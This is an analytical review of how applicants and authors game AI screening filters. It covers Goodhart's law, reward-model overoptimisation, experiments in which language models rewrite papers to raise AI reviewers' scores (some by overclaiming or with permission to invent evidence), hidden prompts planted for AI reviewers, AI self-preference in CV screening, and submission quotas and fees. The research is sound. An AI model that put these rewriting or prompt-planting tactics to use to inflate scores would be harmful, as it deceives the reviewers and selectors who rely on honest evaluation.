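Learning to game a filter is more worthwhile when many selectors use it. If it takes 20 hours to learn what a filter rewards, and the knowledge is worth one hour per application, an applicant must send more than 20 applications before the benefit exceeds the time spent learning. Few people apply to one employer that often, but an applicant may well send that many applications to different employers that use the same screening model.

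Gaming is attractive when getting caught carries no penalty beyond rejection, because rejection deters almost nobody who would have been rejected anyway. Suppose an hour of gaming raises the chance of acceptance by ten percentage points, and acceptance is worth 100 hours of the entrant's time. After subtracting the hour spent, the entrant gains nine hours on average. If the selector detects 5% of gamed entries, the penalty would have to be worth more than 180 hours to deter this, nearly twice the value of acceptance.

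### How a score comes apart from quality

A score can be a good guide to quality until people work hard to raise it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control.

Suppose an entrant has 40 hours and wants the highest score. Spending *t* hours on quality adds 10√t points, so each extra hour adds less than the one before, while an hour of gaming the filter always adds one point. The entrant spends the first 25 hours on quality, which adds 50 points, and the other 15 on gaming, for a total of 65. If AI doubles the points from an hour of gaming to two, the entrant stops working on quality after 6.25 hours. The total rises to 92.5, but quality falls from 50 points to 25. A selector who sees only the scores would think the entries had improved.

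AI developers know this problem well from training language models. They often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. At first, people like the answers better as the scores rise, but with enough training the scores can keep rising while the answers get worse. The more recent studies described earlier, of systems that pick from many answers, found a similar reversal in some settings, including robot control.

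A rare but very large scoring error may never matter in a small pool of honest entries. But an entrant who discovers what triggers the error can reproduce it every time, and so can anyone they tell. A filter that is accurate on honest entries can therefore still be gamed.

### Secrecy, lotteries and changing filters

Keeping the filter secret is the obvious defence, and Hardt and colleagues allow that some filters may work well only if they stay secret. But they object that information leaks, and that outsiders can often work out the rule from who gets accepted. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. In terms of the earlier table, secrecy may make inflation more unequal, which does more damage than equal inflation.

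Hiding the selection rule can also backfire when entrants guess at it. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a selector who learns from mistakes. If the selector publishes the current rule, entrants who can't pass it have no reason to change their features, so the selector sees their true ones. If the rule is hidden, entrants respond to an average of past rules, as students might respond to last year's admission cut-offs. Those who can't pass the current rule may then change their features anyway, and the selector learns less from each mistake.

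In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight entrants give each past rule relative to the next more recent one. If γ is 0.9, selectors make ten times as many mistakes. In other cases, the multiplier is the largest number of different original entries that entrants could make look identical. These worst-case results apply to selectors who don't randomize, and we can conclude little from them about a filter whose past decisions entrants never see.

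Randomness discourages faking by reducing the reward for a slightly higher score. In the example with a pass mark of 70, acceptance is worth ten hours and a point takes an hour to fake. Suppose the selector instead lets the chance of acceptance rise steadily from zero at 60 points to certainty at 80. Each extra point is now worth half an hour, so nobody fakes any. But an entry that deserves 65 gets in a quarter of the time, and one that deserves 75 misses out a quarter of the time. Raising the pass mark to 80 would have avoided those errors, but entrants would have wasted a lot of effort faking points. The lottery also stops working once AI can fake a point in less than half an hour.

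Frankel and Kartik cite Braverman and Garg, who argue for random allocation because it improves accuracy and reduces the effort spent on manipulation. But Qian and Yu show that no lottery can make reports useful when gaming ability is spread widely enough.

A selector can also keep changing the filter. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* considers it unlikely that anyone could game such preferences for long, because they shift whenever developers update the models. These shifts protect a selector only if entrants adapt more slowly than the filter changes. When the new version is a public model, entrants can start testing drafts on it the same day.

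*A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023) describes a model in which repeated updates to the filter settle in one of two places, depending on whether the selector anticipates entrants' responses or reacts to them. In Frankel and Kartik's example, reacting leads to the weight of 0.68 and anticipating to 0.59, which is more accurate and leaves less reason to game. With a simple pass mark, anticipating instead means setting the mark higher. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* finds that, for a broad class of cost functions, this burdens entrants more than reacting does.

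## Experiments with entries written for AI judges

To test whether AI judges can be gamed, researchers have had an AI system rewrite papers and compared the judges' scores for the old and new versions. Most of the papers come from machine learning, where one conference, ICLR, publishes even the submissions it rejects. The rewriting is visible and breaks no conference rule. Some authors have instead hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, a practice that most conferences forbid and punish with rejection.

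### How far scores move

In the simplest approach, Baumann and colleagues gave a language model the full text of a paper and an AI review of it, then asked for a single rewrite, which cost about $0.25. They tested this on 60 ICLR 2026 papers, using four prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three judges (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The rewriting model ran no new experiments, but nothing prevented it from changing a paper's substance, and some rewrites added interpretations that the findings didn't support.

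Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, set tighter limits on edits but searched much more extensively for ones that improved the reviews. Their system could not change tables, figures, equations, proofs or numerical results. It could reword the methods and freely rewrite the parts that frame the work, such as the abstract and discussion. It revised each paper for up to eight rounds in response to the judge's reviews, keeping a new version only if the reviews improved. Across more than 500 unpublished preprints and three judges (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini), scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point.

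That gain is large compared with the gap between accepted and rejected papers. When the same judges scored 64 older ICLR papers, the accepted ones averaged only 0.9 to 1.2 points more than the rejected ones. Choosing the best of several versions favours those that scored well by luck, but repeated reviews of the same version differed so little that luck could explain only about 0.2 points of the gain.

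Hatzel and colleagues found a much weaker effect in 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review. Qwen3.6-35B both edited and judged the papers for ten rounds. The researchers tried three sets of editing instructions: one allowed only cosmetic edits, a default version neither banned nor invited deeper changes, and a dishonest version allowed the model to invent evidence. They also had the model score the unedited papers repeatedly.

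| Editing | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Default | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Cosmetic only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Dishonest | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Even without edits, 27% of papers scored higher the last time they were judged than the first, because the judge's scores vary from run to run. Cosmetic editing therefore added only about nine percentage points to the share of papers whose scores rose, and cut about six points from the share whose scores fell. Only cosmetic editing had an effect that met the researchers' strict statistical threshold (p < 0.001) in the full sample. Dishonest editing met it only among rejected papers, where 40% of scores rose and 23% fell.

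Surprisingly, permission to lie didn't help more. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training held it back, or that its changes made the papers inconsistent. The model mostly added to the methods and rarely invented results, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a determined cheat could achieve.

An author can also gain by changing very little of a paper. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote only the abstract, about 3.5% of the text. Their main test used 80 rejected conference papers, half of them AI-generated, with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini as judges. The process took about five minutes and $1 per paper.

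The researchers tried three styles of rewriting, one of which allowed exaggeration. Counting only each paper's best-scoring style, scores rose for more than 60% of papers. The rise was statistically significant for about 38% of papers, based on eight reviews of each version. Chance alone should produce a significant rise for at most about 15%. The significant gains averaged 1.31 points with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT. These averages leave out the papers for which the method failed, so they are not comparable with Yang and colleagues' 1.21, which covers every paper.

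Li and colleagues also tested 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*, which are about twice as long. The strongest style succeeded on four of them with Gemini and on one with GPT, and one in 20 is no more than chance would produce.

### Why the gains differ

Yang and colleagues ran several methods on the same subset of papers, which shows how much the method matters.

| Method | Gain with Sonnet 4 | Gain with Sonnet 4.5 |
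|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| Repeated rewriting of the abstract | +0.46 | +0.27 |
| Repeated rewriting of the whole paper with a fixed set of edits | +0.90 | +0.55 |
| Repeated rewriting adapted to the reviews, keeping the best version | +1.53 | +1.02 |

The single rewrite gained roughly what Baumann and colleagues found. Repeating the rewrite helped, and adapting to the reviews and discarding failed attempts helped further. Hatzel and colleagues' result was probably weak in large part because their experiment kept failed attempts, with each round building on the previous one even if the score had fallen. Their most successful setting also allowed only cosmetic edits, and in Yang and colleagues' experiment local polishing was among the least effective changes. The most effective ones changed a paper's interpretation of its results or its comparison with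 earlier work.

Some judges are also easier to influence than others. Yang and colleagues' full method raised the scores of 87% of papers by at least a point when Sonnet 4 was the judge, but only 58% when GPT-5-mini was.

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) used the newest judges. The researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 produce 4,080 rewrites of 120 ICLR 2026 papers, with instructions to keep the methods, reported values and findings. Most rewrites strengthened or toned down one of six aspects of the writing.

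The judges responded most to how a paper presented its evidence and novelty. Giving the existing evidence more emphasis raised scores by an average of 0.29 points, and giving it less lowered them by 0.30. Claiming novelty more boldly raised scores by 0.19 points, and claiming it more cautiously lowered them by 0.35. An AI filter may therefore penalize authors who make cautious claims, even if nobody tries to exploit it.

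Other rewrites strengthened all six aspects at once. The table shows the average change in score under ordinary reviewing instructions.

| Judge | Rewritten by GPT-5.5 | Rewritten by Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | +0.08 | +0.46 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.12 | +0.47 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +0.06 | +0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.14 | +0.19 |

Rewriting raised the scores from GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5, the most capable of these judges, less than it raised the others'. After Opus reviewed its own rewrite and revised the paper again, GPT-5.5's average score was 0.38 points above the original, and the share of papers it rated 6 or higher rose by 21 percentage points. A second rewrite without a review did about as well on average across the judges, and a third added little.

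Li and colleagues also tried telling the judges to require concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Average scores fell by 1.36 points, but the judges remained about as sensitive to rewriting. Selectors should not expect stricter instructions like these to make an AI filter harder to game.

None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. The rhetoric results give some reason to expect smaller effects with better judges, but better models will also do the rewriting. In that study, changing the rewriter from GPT-5.5 to Opus mattered at least as much as changing the judge.

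### Whether other judges are fooled too

An author usually doesn't know which model a selector uses. In a subset of Yang and colleagues' papers, rewriting raised scores by an average of 1.42 points when the same model revised and judged the paper, and by 0.88 when a different model judged it. The rewrites thus kept 62% of their effect under a different judge, whereas the correlation between AI reviewers' scores would suggest half. In the weakest pairing, papers tuned to GPT-5-mini gained only 0.13 points when Sonnet 4.5 judged them. Scores also rose when the judge used NeurIPS or ICML reviewing guidelines instead of ICLR's.

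In the abstract experiment, Li and colleagues similarly found that rewrites succeeded less often with a different model, but the successful ones gained about as much.

Writing an entry with the judge's own model isn't always an advantage. In the rhetoric study, all five judges, including GPT-5.5, scored Opus's combined rewrites higher than GPT-5.5's. An author may do better with the available model that writes best than with the judge's model.

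There is much less evidence about human judges. Hatzel and colleagues did not test them, and the people in Yang and colleagues' study checked whether the content had changed but did not score the papers. Baumann and colleagues argue that a trick that works on one human reviewer may not work on another, whereas one rewriting strategy can raise scores from several AI models. That is plausible, but testing it would require experts to score the original and rewritten versions of many papers without knowing which was which.

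The closest study to such a test, *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), compares whole papers instead of rewrites. It pairs 100 human-written ICLR papers with papers an AI system wrote on the same topics. The system predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments, and the researchers capped its claimed improvements at the level of the matching human paper. In an updated version of the study, GPT-5.5 judged the papers and scored the AI-written ones significantly higher. Human reviewers did not share this preference. They also saw value in some human-written papers about risks and limitations that the AI judge kept scoring low, even after several revisions.

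This suggests that an entry can appeal to AI judges without appealing to people. But a paper with predicted results differs from a real paper with a new abstract, which might well sway human reviewers.

### The objection that rewriting improves papers

The gains would be little cause for worry if they came from clearer writing and from authors fixing what reviewers complained about. A clearer paper deserves a somewhat higher score, and peer review is meant to prompt such fixes.

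Clearer writing doesn't seem to explain most of the score increases. In the abstract experiment, scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, although the research was the same. The most effective abstracts were slightly less fluent than the originals by a standard statistical measure. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, the AI judge first criticized a paper for using only two datasets. The rewrite called the datasets complementary, and the judge then listed them as a strength, though it still mentioned the narrow scope. The paper's score rose from 3 to 6.

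However, Yang and colleagues meant their edits to change only presentation, and some also changed content. Three people compared 30 pairs of versions without knowing which was the original, and judged that only 20 pairs kept the same scientific content. On a scale where 2 means unchanged, the experimental setup scored 1.93 and the method 1.87, but the conclusions and main claims scored only 0.97. Yang and colleagues treat this as a difference in framing, but drawing a stronger conclusion from the same evidence changes the substance, often for the worse. Some of the gain may therefore come from overclaiming.

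Yang and colleagues found that the AI judges' praise grew in 86% of rounds, while their criticism became harsher in 32%. Criticism also became harsher in about one in six of the rounds that raised the overall score, so an editor who reads the criticisms may notice problems that the score doesn't reflect.

AI systems can also make real improvements in response to reviews. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that edits code, runs new experiments and then updates the paper. Over five rounds of revision on 30 ICLR papers, 25 of which had been rejected, it resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons, thin evidence or unclear writing. It resolved only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the ideas, such as a lack of novelty. The low rate for ideas is partly a limit of the experiment, because the system was told to keep each paper's central contribution.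 It also matches ordinary experience, since a lack of novelty can't be fixed by doing more work on the same idea.

The AI reviewer that guided the revisions scored each paper's best version 1.16 points above the original on average. A second AI reviewer, which the system never consulted, scored the gain at 0.65 points, or 56% as much. Vats and colleagues take this agreement as evidence of genuine improvement, but Yang and colleagues' rewrites kept 62% of their gain under a different judge without adding any experiments. So a second AI judge can't reliably tell an improved paper from a repackaged one. The new experiments in Vats and colleagues' revisions are better evidence because someone can check them.

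The scores also don't distinguish rewriting from new experiments. Rewriting alone raised scores by 1.21 points in one study and new experiments raised them by 1.16 in the other, though the papers and judges differed. Vats and colleagues' full process cost about $65 per paper and a new abstract cost $1, so an author who cares only about the score has little reason to run the experiments.

Weak papers seem to gain most. In Hatzel and colleagues' study, cosmetic editing raised the scores of 42% of rejected papers and lowered those of 19%, compared with 33% and 24% of accepted papers. The editing could have helped by fixing flaws or by hiding them, since weak papers have more flaws. *LLM-REVal* also reports that revisions guided by AI reviews improved quality, particularly in papers that started out weak. But Yang and colleagues found that scores levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5 out of 10 when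 papers had real gaps in their experiments.

Baumann and colleagues add that even edits that are harmless on their own could be harmful if everyone makes them. Their rewritten papers were 6.5% more similar to one another than the originals, on a measure of closeness in meaning and style. If AI judges decide which papers get in, authors may all gradually adopt the style those judges favour.

### Job applicants who use the judge's model

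*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) measures how strongly AI judges favour their own writing. The researchers started with 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI was in wide use. They had several language models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, write new versions of each CV, then asked the same models to compare versions. These models are all much older than today's.

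Most of the models strongly preferred their own versions to the human-written ones, even after the researchers controlled for content quality. The models were less consistent when choosing between their own CVs and those written by other models. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own over Llama's and, less strongly, over GPT-4o's, while GPT-4o and Llama showed no consistent preference for their own.

Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the judge's own model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs. If 10% of the applicants with human-written CVs were shortlisted, for example, 12.3% to 16% of those who used the judge's model would be. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. Because the comparison is with human-written CVs, it doesn't show how much applicants gain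 from choosing the judge's model over another. With a judge like GPT-4o, most of the advantage may come from using any capable model.

The objection about real improvement applies here too, since a language model may write a clearer CV. But simple changes to the judging reduced the models' preference for their own CVs over human ones by 17% to 63%. Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore who or what had written a CV and to consider only its substance. They also tried a majority vote that included smaller models, which are worse at recognizing their own writing. At least part of the preference therefore seems to come from style and not from anything about the candidate.

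The experiment used real CVs but simulated the hiring. Real employers may also look at test results or references, or have a recruiter read the applications, which would make the advantage smaller.

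## Limits, fees and smaller rewards

A selector who can't rely on a filter to sort a large number of entries can try to reduce that number by charging more to enter, offering a smaller reward, or limiting how many entries each person may send. Many journals, conferences and funders have adopted per-person limits since 2025.

### Quotas in force

A *quota* limits how many entries one entrant may make in a given period. The table shows five recent quotas. TMLR is the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and JPART is the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory*.

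| Selector | Limit for each person | Whose quota a joint entry uses | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 2 papers a month | The submitter's | October 2026 |
| TMLR | An annual budget | Every author's, but less for papers with more authors | July 2026 |
| JPART | 3 papers a year, with at most 2 desk rejections | Every author's | July 2026 |
| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers | Every author's | 2026 |
| US National Institutes of Health | 6 grant applications a year | The principal investigator's | September 2025 |

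arXiv calls its cap a stopgap. Before AI, Boboris explains, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few people far above it. The cap gives arXiv time to improve its tools and decide what a reasonable rate is now. Submissions had roughly doubled in two years, or about 3% a month, and in the first month of the cap they rose by 4.4%. So the total gives no sign that the cap worked, although one month is little to go on and the rise might have been larger without it.

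JPART (2026) received 45 to 50 papers a month in autumn 2023 and 119 in April 2026. Its editors argue that people who generate papers quickly leave journals to do checking that authors should do themselves. The limit on desk rejections makes the cap tighter for weak authors, because anyone whose first two papers are desk-rejected cannot submit a third. This happens about half the time if each paper has a 70% chance of desk rejection, and 4% of the time if the chance is 20%. The journal allows one extra paper and one extra desk rejection in 2026, and will review the policy in June 2027.

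ICLR's chairs find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but they set the limit that high to protect junior researchers, who often can't control how many papers their supervisor signs. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded 20 the year before, and none of them had more than 20 accepted. A limit that affects so few people can't do much to reduce total submissions. In a social media post, Hiemstra (2026) put submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000 and shared another post with the claim that the conference had received more than in all previous years combined.

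The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, introduced its cap together with limits on the use of AI in applications, according to a news report that Shah (2026) cites in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* Journals have since adopted caps too. *The Accounting Review* now limits each author to eight new submissions in any 24 months, Lawford reports, and the American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) dates from November.

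A quota limits entries per person, so its effect depends on how many people send them. In the running example, suppose 500 people send five entries each, and 100 of these people have one good entry each. If the quota is one and everyone picks their best, the judges receive the original pool of 500 entries, including 100 good ones. If 2,500 people send one entry each, the quota changes nothing. If the 100 good entries come from 50 people with two each, the quota excludes 50 good entries.

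Avasthi (2026) criticizes arXiv on the basis of that last loss. Someone using AI and lab automation may now get from a question to a result in days, but the cap makes the amount of science on record depend on the hours volunteer moderators can spare. The complaint is stronger against an archive, which has room for everything, than against a journal with few places. But moderators' hours are limited with or without a cap, and without one a careful author's paper waits in the same queue as all the others.

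### Co-authors and extra accounts

arXiv counts each paper only against the submitter's limit, so co-authors can take turns submitting. Five people who always write together can still post ten papers a month. The blogger telescoper (2026) predicted the day after the announcement that large collaborations would take turns this way.

JPART closes this gap by counting each paper in full toward every author's limit, which penalizes collaboration. A paper with ten authors takes about as much reviewing as a paper with one, yet it counts toward ten people's limits. Once a supervisor reaches the limit, their students can't submit papers they wrote together unless the supervisor's name is removed.

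When authors exceed a submission limit, the organizers must decide which papers to reject. If two coauthors are each one paper over, rejecting a paper they share brings both within the limit, while a poorly designed rule might reject two papers. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) presents a method for meeting the limits while keeping as many papers as possible. On 11 years of ICLR data, it avoided up to 19% of unnecessary desk rejections.

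A fairer quota would charge each author less for a joint paper, but then authors can gain by adding names. Shah looks for the largest discount that doesn't reward this. He uses a formula for credit, supported by surveys of researchers, in which the lead author of a paper with *a* authors gets a share of 1/H, where

H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/a

With five authors, the lead author's share is 0.44. Shah's *harmonic quota* charges each author

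N₁/N∞ + (1 − N₁/N∞)/H

where N₁ is the number of papers a person may submit alone and N∞ is a ceiling that no number of co-authors can lift.

Suppose N₁ is 2 and N∞ is 20. An honest author submits two solo papers and earns two units of credit. The table shows what happens if the author instead lists four people who did nothing as coauthors on every paper.

| Charge to each author | Cost of a five-author paper | Papers allowed | Lead author's total credit |
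|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Equal shares | 0.20 | 10 | 4.38 |
| Harmonic | 0.49 | 4 | 1.75 |

Padding the author list more than doubles the author's credit with equal shares but lowers it under the harmonic quota. Trading authorships under that quota doesn't help either. If two solo authors add each other's names to their papers, each paper counts 0.70 against each author's quota, so together they can submit only two papers instead of four.

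However, an author who pads the author list still sends the journal four papers instead of two. The rule makes padding pointless for people who want credit in Shah's sense, but a university that counts every paper on a CV as one paper would still reward it. The main obstacle is then finding four people with quota to spare, since the added authors use up their quota too.

TMLR uses a generalized version that lets the organizers choose how many papers a member of a large team may submit. A generous limit for large teams makes it worthwhile again to pad papers with extra authors. If solo authors may submit two papers and members of 20-person teams may submit ten, an author who pads every paper to 20 names earns 2.8 units of credit instead of two.

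An entrant can also get around a quota by opening more accounts. If a new account takes an hour to set up and comes with two submissions, each additional entry takes half an hour, so the quota works like a small fee. Researchers gain little from extra accounts because they want papers under their own names. The risk is greater in bug bounties and on freelance sites, where many people use pseudonyms.

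### Making authors choose

Lawford argues that a quota can also improve the average entry. An author with M drafts who may submit only K has a reason to send the best K, so the author does some of the judging. If the quality of drafts is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the submitted papers have an average quality of

1 − (K + 1) / [2(M + 1)]

With a quota of two, the submitted drafts average 0.70 for an author with four drafts and 0.86 for one with ten. Without a quota, the author would submit everything, and the average would be 0.50. So a quota is more useful when authors can produce many drafts, though the same ability overloads a journal without one. The additional drafts don't have to be good, because the author doesn't submit the bad ones.

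Authors need to rank their drafts correctly, but they don't need to know how good the drafts are. An author who overrates all ten equally will still send the best two. If the ranking is guesswork, the average falls back to 0.50. If it captures half of the real difference in quality, the average for ten drafts is 0.68.

Lawford's result covers a single journal. If the author sends the other eight drafts elsewhere, reviewers as a group read as much as before. The quota counts submissions rather than acceptances, which matters because a limit on acceptances gives authors no reason to choose before they submit.

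### Whether authors can rank their own work

There is some evidence that authors can judge which of their own papers are best. At ICML, authors with several submissions ranked their own papers, and Su and colleagues (2026), whom Lawford cites, found that these rankings predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did. Authors may have raised their favourites' citations by promoting them. The result is still impressive, and citations are at least a measure that reviewers don't control.

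Authors are much worse at judging their chances. In a conference survey by Rastogi and colleagues (2024), the median author gave their paper a 70% chance of acceptance, but about 25% of papers were accepted. People can overrate all their papers and still rank them correctly, so this is consistent with the ranking result. But overconfidence makes fees a weaker deterrent. Suppose an author values acceptance at $1,000 and the paper has a 25% chance. A $300 fee should deter them, but an author who believes the chance is 70% would pay up to $700.

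Authors also can't rank their papers well unless they understand them. In September 2026, TMLR reported that one of its editors had invited authors from ten submissions to discuss their work, and that most couldn't answer basic or technical questions about it. The editor had picked papers already headed for desk rejection, so this isn't evidence about typical authors. But authors like these presumably produce the most drafts, so it matters most that a quota works on them. They could ask an AI model to choose for them, but that would select for whatever AI judges rate highly.

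From January 2027, TMLR will require some authors to take an automated interview before full review, according to its *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026). An interview takes little effort for someone who did the work and a lot for someone who didn't, so it could restore some of the information that writing a paper used to provide.

Authors may also rank by something other than quality. A quota rewards them for choosing the papers most likely to be accepted, which could be the safest or most polished. In 2026, ICML used authors' self-rankings to flag papers whose review scores disagreed with their rank, so that senior reviewers could re-examine them. Once authors know that a high rank can save a paper from rejection, they have a reason to give it to a paper they expect to be rejected, and the rankings may become less honest than those in the experiment.

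### When a quota beats a fee

A fee can reduce submissions as much as a quota does without limiting how many each person submits, so someone with five excellent drafts can pay to submit them all and someone with none can stay out. A fee therefore selects better than a quota if everyone responds to it in the same way. With ten drafts per author and an average of two submissions each, Lawford's formulas give an average quality of 0.90 for the fee and 0.86 for the quota.

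But people do not respond in the same way, because $100 means less to a professor with a grant than to a student without one. Let *d* be the quality below which the fee makes an author hold a draft back. A quota does at least as well as the fee if

variance of d + 2 × covariance of d with the author's general quality ≥ K(M − K) / [M²(M + 1)]

For ten drafts and a quota of two, the right side is only 0.0145, so it takes little variation in sensitivity to the fee for the quota to do as well. Suppose all authors are equally good, but half feel the fee 15% more than average and half feel it 15% less. The more sensitive half hold back drafts below 0.92 and send an average of 0.8 papers each, while the others hold back drafts below 0.68 and send 3.2. The average quality of the submissions is 0.86, the same as with the quota. If sensitivity varies more than this, the quota gives higher average quality.

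The effect of a fee depends on how authors' sensitivity to it is related to the quality of their papers. If the best authors tend to be short of money, the fee drives away the best papers. The fee works better than the example suggests if grants go to the best authors and pay their fees.

As authors produce more drafts, the fee must rise to keep submissions constant, and it can eventually exclude some authors completely. Suppose each author has 12 drafts, reviewers can handle an average of two per author, and the fee burdens half of the authors at least 1.5 times as much as the others. Lawford shows that this half then submits nothing, although their drafts are just as good, while each of the others submits four papers. The average quality of submissions is 0.83, compared with 0.88 under a quota. This difference shrinks towards zero as the number of drafts grows, but the same authors still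 submit nothing.

This complete exclusion depends on quality having an upper limit. Without one, even a weak author occasionally has a draft good enough to justify the fee. The comparison also assumes that authors rank their drafts correctly, and it leaves out what the journal could do with the fees.

### What fees and delays do

In *The Price of Submission*, Fourie (2026) surveyed the 500 highest-ranked economics journals that anyone may submit to. Of these, 113 charge a submission fee, and the median fee is about $143. Among the top 50 journals, 68% charge a fee, compared with 2% of the bottom 50. In a smaller group with comparable data, 23 journals had raised their fee since 2019 and one had lowered it.

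A fee deters authors only if it exceeds what they gain by trying a journal before the next one. Suppose publication is worth 100 units at a top journal and 60 at the next one down, which would certainly accept the paper. An author with a 10% chance at the top journal gains an average of 0.1 × 40 = 4 units by trying it first. If the attempt is free and immediate, every author with any chance at the top journal should try it first.

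Long waits also deter authors, as fees do. If the top journal takes so long to decide that any result loses 5% of its value, the attempt is worth 0.95 × 64 − 60 = 0.8 units to this author, and any fee above that will deter them. An author with a 50% chance still gains 16 units. So a slow journal needs a smaller fee than a fast one to deter the same author, and a long wait may be a strong deterrent even at a journal with no fee.

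According to Lawford, Cotton (2013) found that combining a moderate fee with a moderate delay screens authors best in his model. This makes sense if some authors are short of money and others are short of time, because using only one would put the whole burden on one group. But a delay wastes authors' time, while a fee gives the journal money to spend on reviewing.

The fee may not buy much reviewing. If a journal sends half its submissions to reviewers and gets three reports on each, it needs 1.5 reports per submission, so a $143 submission fee would pay $95 per report. Fourie's data can't show whether that would persuade more people to review. Lopez-Lira and Seyfi (2026), whom Lawford cites, calculate the best fee and reviewing capacity for a journal whose submissions grow because of AI.

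Fees can also move reviewing work to other journals. If half of the papers go on to another journal after each attempt, up to a maximum of five journals, each paper goes through an average of 1.94 reviewing processes. If all of them go on, each goes through five. Fourie notes that a fee reduces the total work only when it makes some authors give up sooner or choose journals that require fewer reports. If authors skip an expensive journal and submit straight to the next, one queue gets shorter and another gets longer. Quotas have the same problem.

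A journal and a conference have recently used fees to respond to the growth in submissions. Lawford reports that *California Management Review* introduced a fee in September 2026 because its existing caps had not been enough. According to Shah, the AI conference IJCAI charged $100 per paper in 2026 but waived the fee if none of the paper's authors had another submission. This policy keeps people with only one paper from being priced out and makes prolific authors pay for the reviewing they request.

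Organizers can also require authors to review in return for submitting, as ACL Rolling Review did in May 2026. It set the extra duties after the submissions had arrived, so they can't have deterred anyone, but they did add reviewing hours. This kind of requirement is weak because an author can avoid almost all the work by handing the review to an AI model.

### Deposits and bans

A flat fee charges strong and weak entries the same. A selector can do better by making the charge depend on the result, as long as it charges weaker entries more on average. Fourie considers a fee that the journal refunds if it desk-rejects the paper. This charges the weakest papers least, though it seems fair to authors who received no review. With a fee of $100, an author whose paper has an 80% chance of desk rejection pays $20 on average, while one whose paper has a 20% chance pays $80.

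A deposit that the journal keeps only after a desk rejection reverses these amounts. The weak paper now costs $80 on average and the strong one $20, which is the difference a signal needs to be useful in Spence's theory. Overconfident authors will still expect to get their money back. A refund months later also doesn't help authors who can't pay the $100 in advance. A fee due only on acceptance avoids this problem but hardly deters anyone, because authors lose only time if they are rejected.

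A ban can work like a deposit that needs no cash, since the author risks losing future access. In 2026, arXiv began to suspend authors for a year if it finds "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked a language model's output, such as invented references or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. CERN Courier (2026) reports that some authors must have papers, typically three, pass peer review elsewhere before arXiv accepts their work freely again. Economist Writing Every Day quotes a post by arXiv's scientific director, who says the purpose is largely to stop people from repeatedly submitting papers that moderators have to reject.

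Honest authors can avoid the ban with little effort. Suppose checking the references takes two hours, and a year's access is worth 200 hours of work to the author. Skipping the check then makes sense only if the chance of a ban is below 1%. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, which also gives people a reason to refuse gift authorship on a paper they haven't read.

But the ban punishes carelessness, so a careful author can still submit a worthless paper. A model that checks its own references removes the evidence of carelessness without improving the research. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the policy but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. arXiv's scientific director told CERN Courier that new detection tools take a lot of work to test and soon become outdated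 as AI improves and users adapt. A ban also does little to deter someone who doesn't plan to submit again.

### The curl bug bounty

The curl project shows what can happen when a selector removes the reward instead. Curl is free software for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has described the project's troubles in a series of blog posts, including *The pressure* (2026).

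The project started paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. Researchers found 87 confirmed flaws and earned more than $100,000. For years, over 15% of reports described a real flaw. In 2025, after a flood of AI-generated reports, the share dropped below 5%, so the team had to examine more than 20 reports on average to find one real flaw. False reports could take a long time to disprove.

People had good reason to keep sending reports. The average reward was about $1,150 per flaw, so even a report with a 5% chance of earning it was worth nearly $60 for ten minutes of prompting. Halving the reward would still have left about $30. When entries take almost no effort, a smaller reward does little to discourage them until it is close to zero.

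Stenberg considered charging people to report. He decided against it because international payments and disputes would create more work, and because a fee would keep out some people who had found real flaws. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, which hosted the programme, told The Stack that projects can curb AI-generated reports without ending payments to reporters, but that open-source projects with few resources may find this harder.

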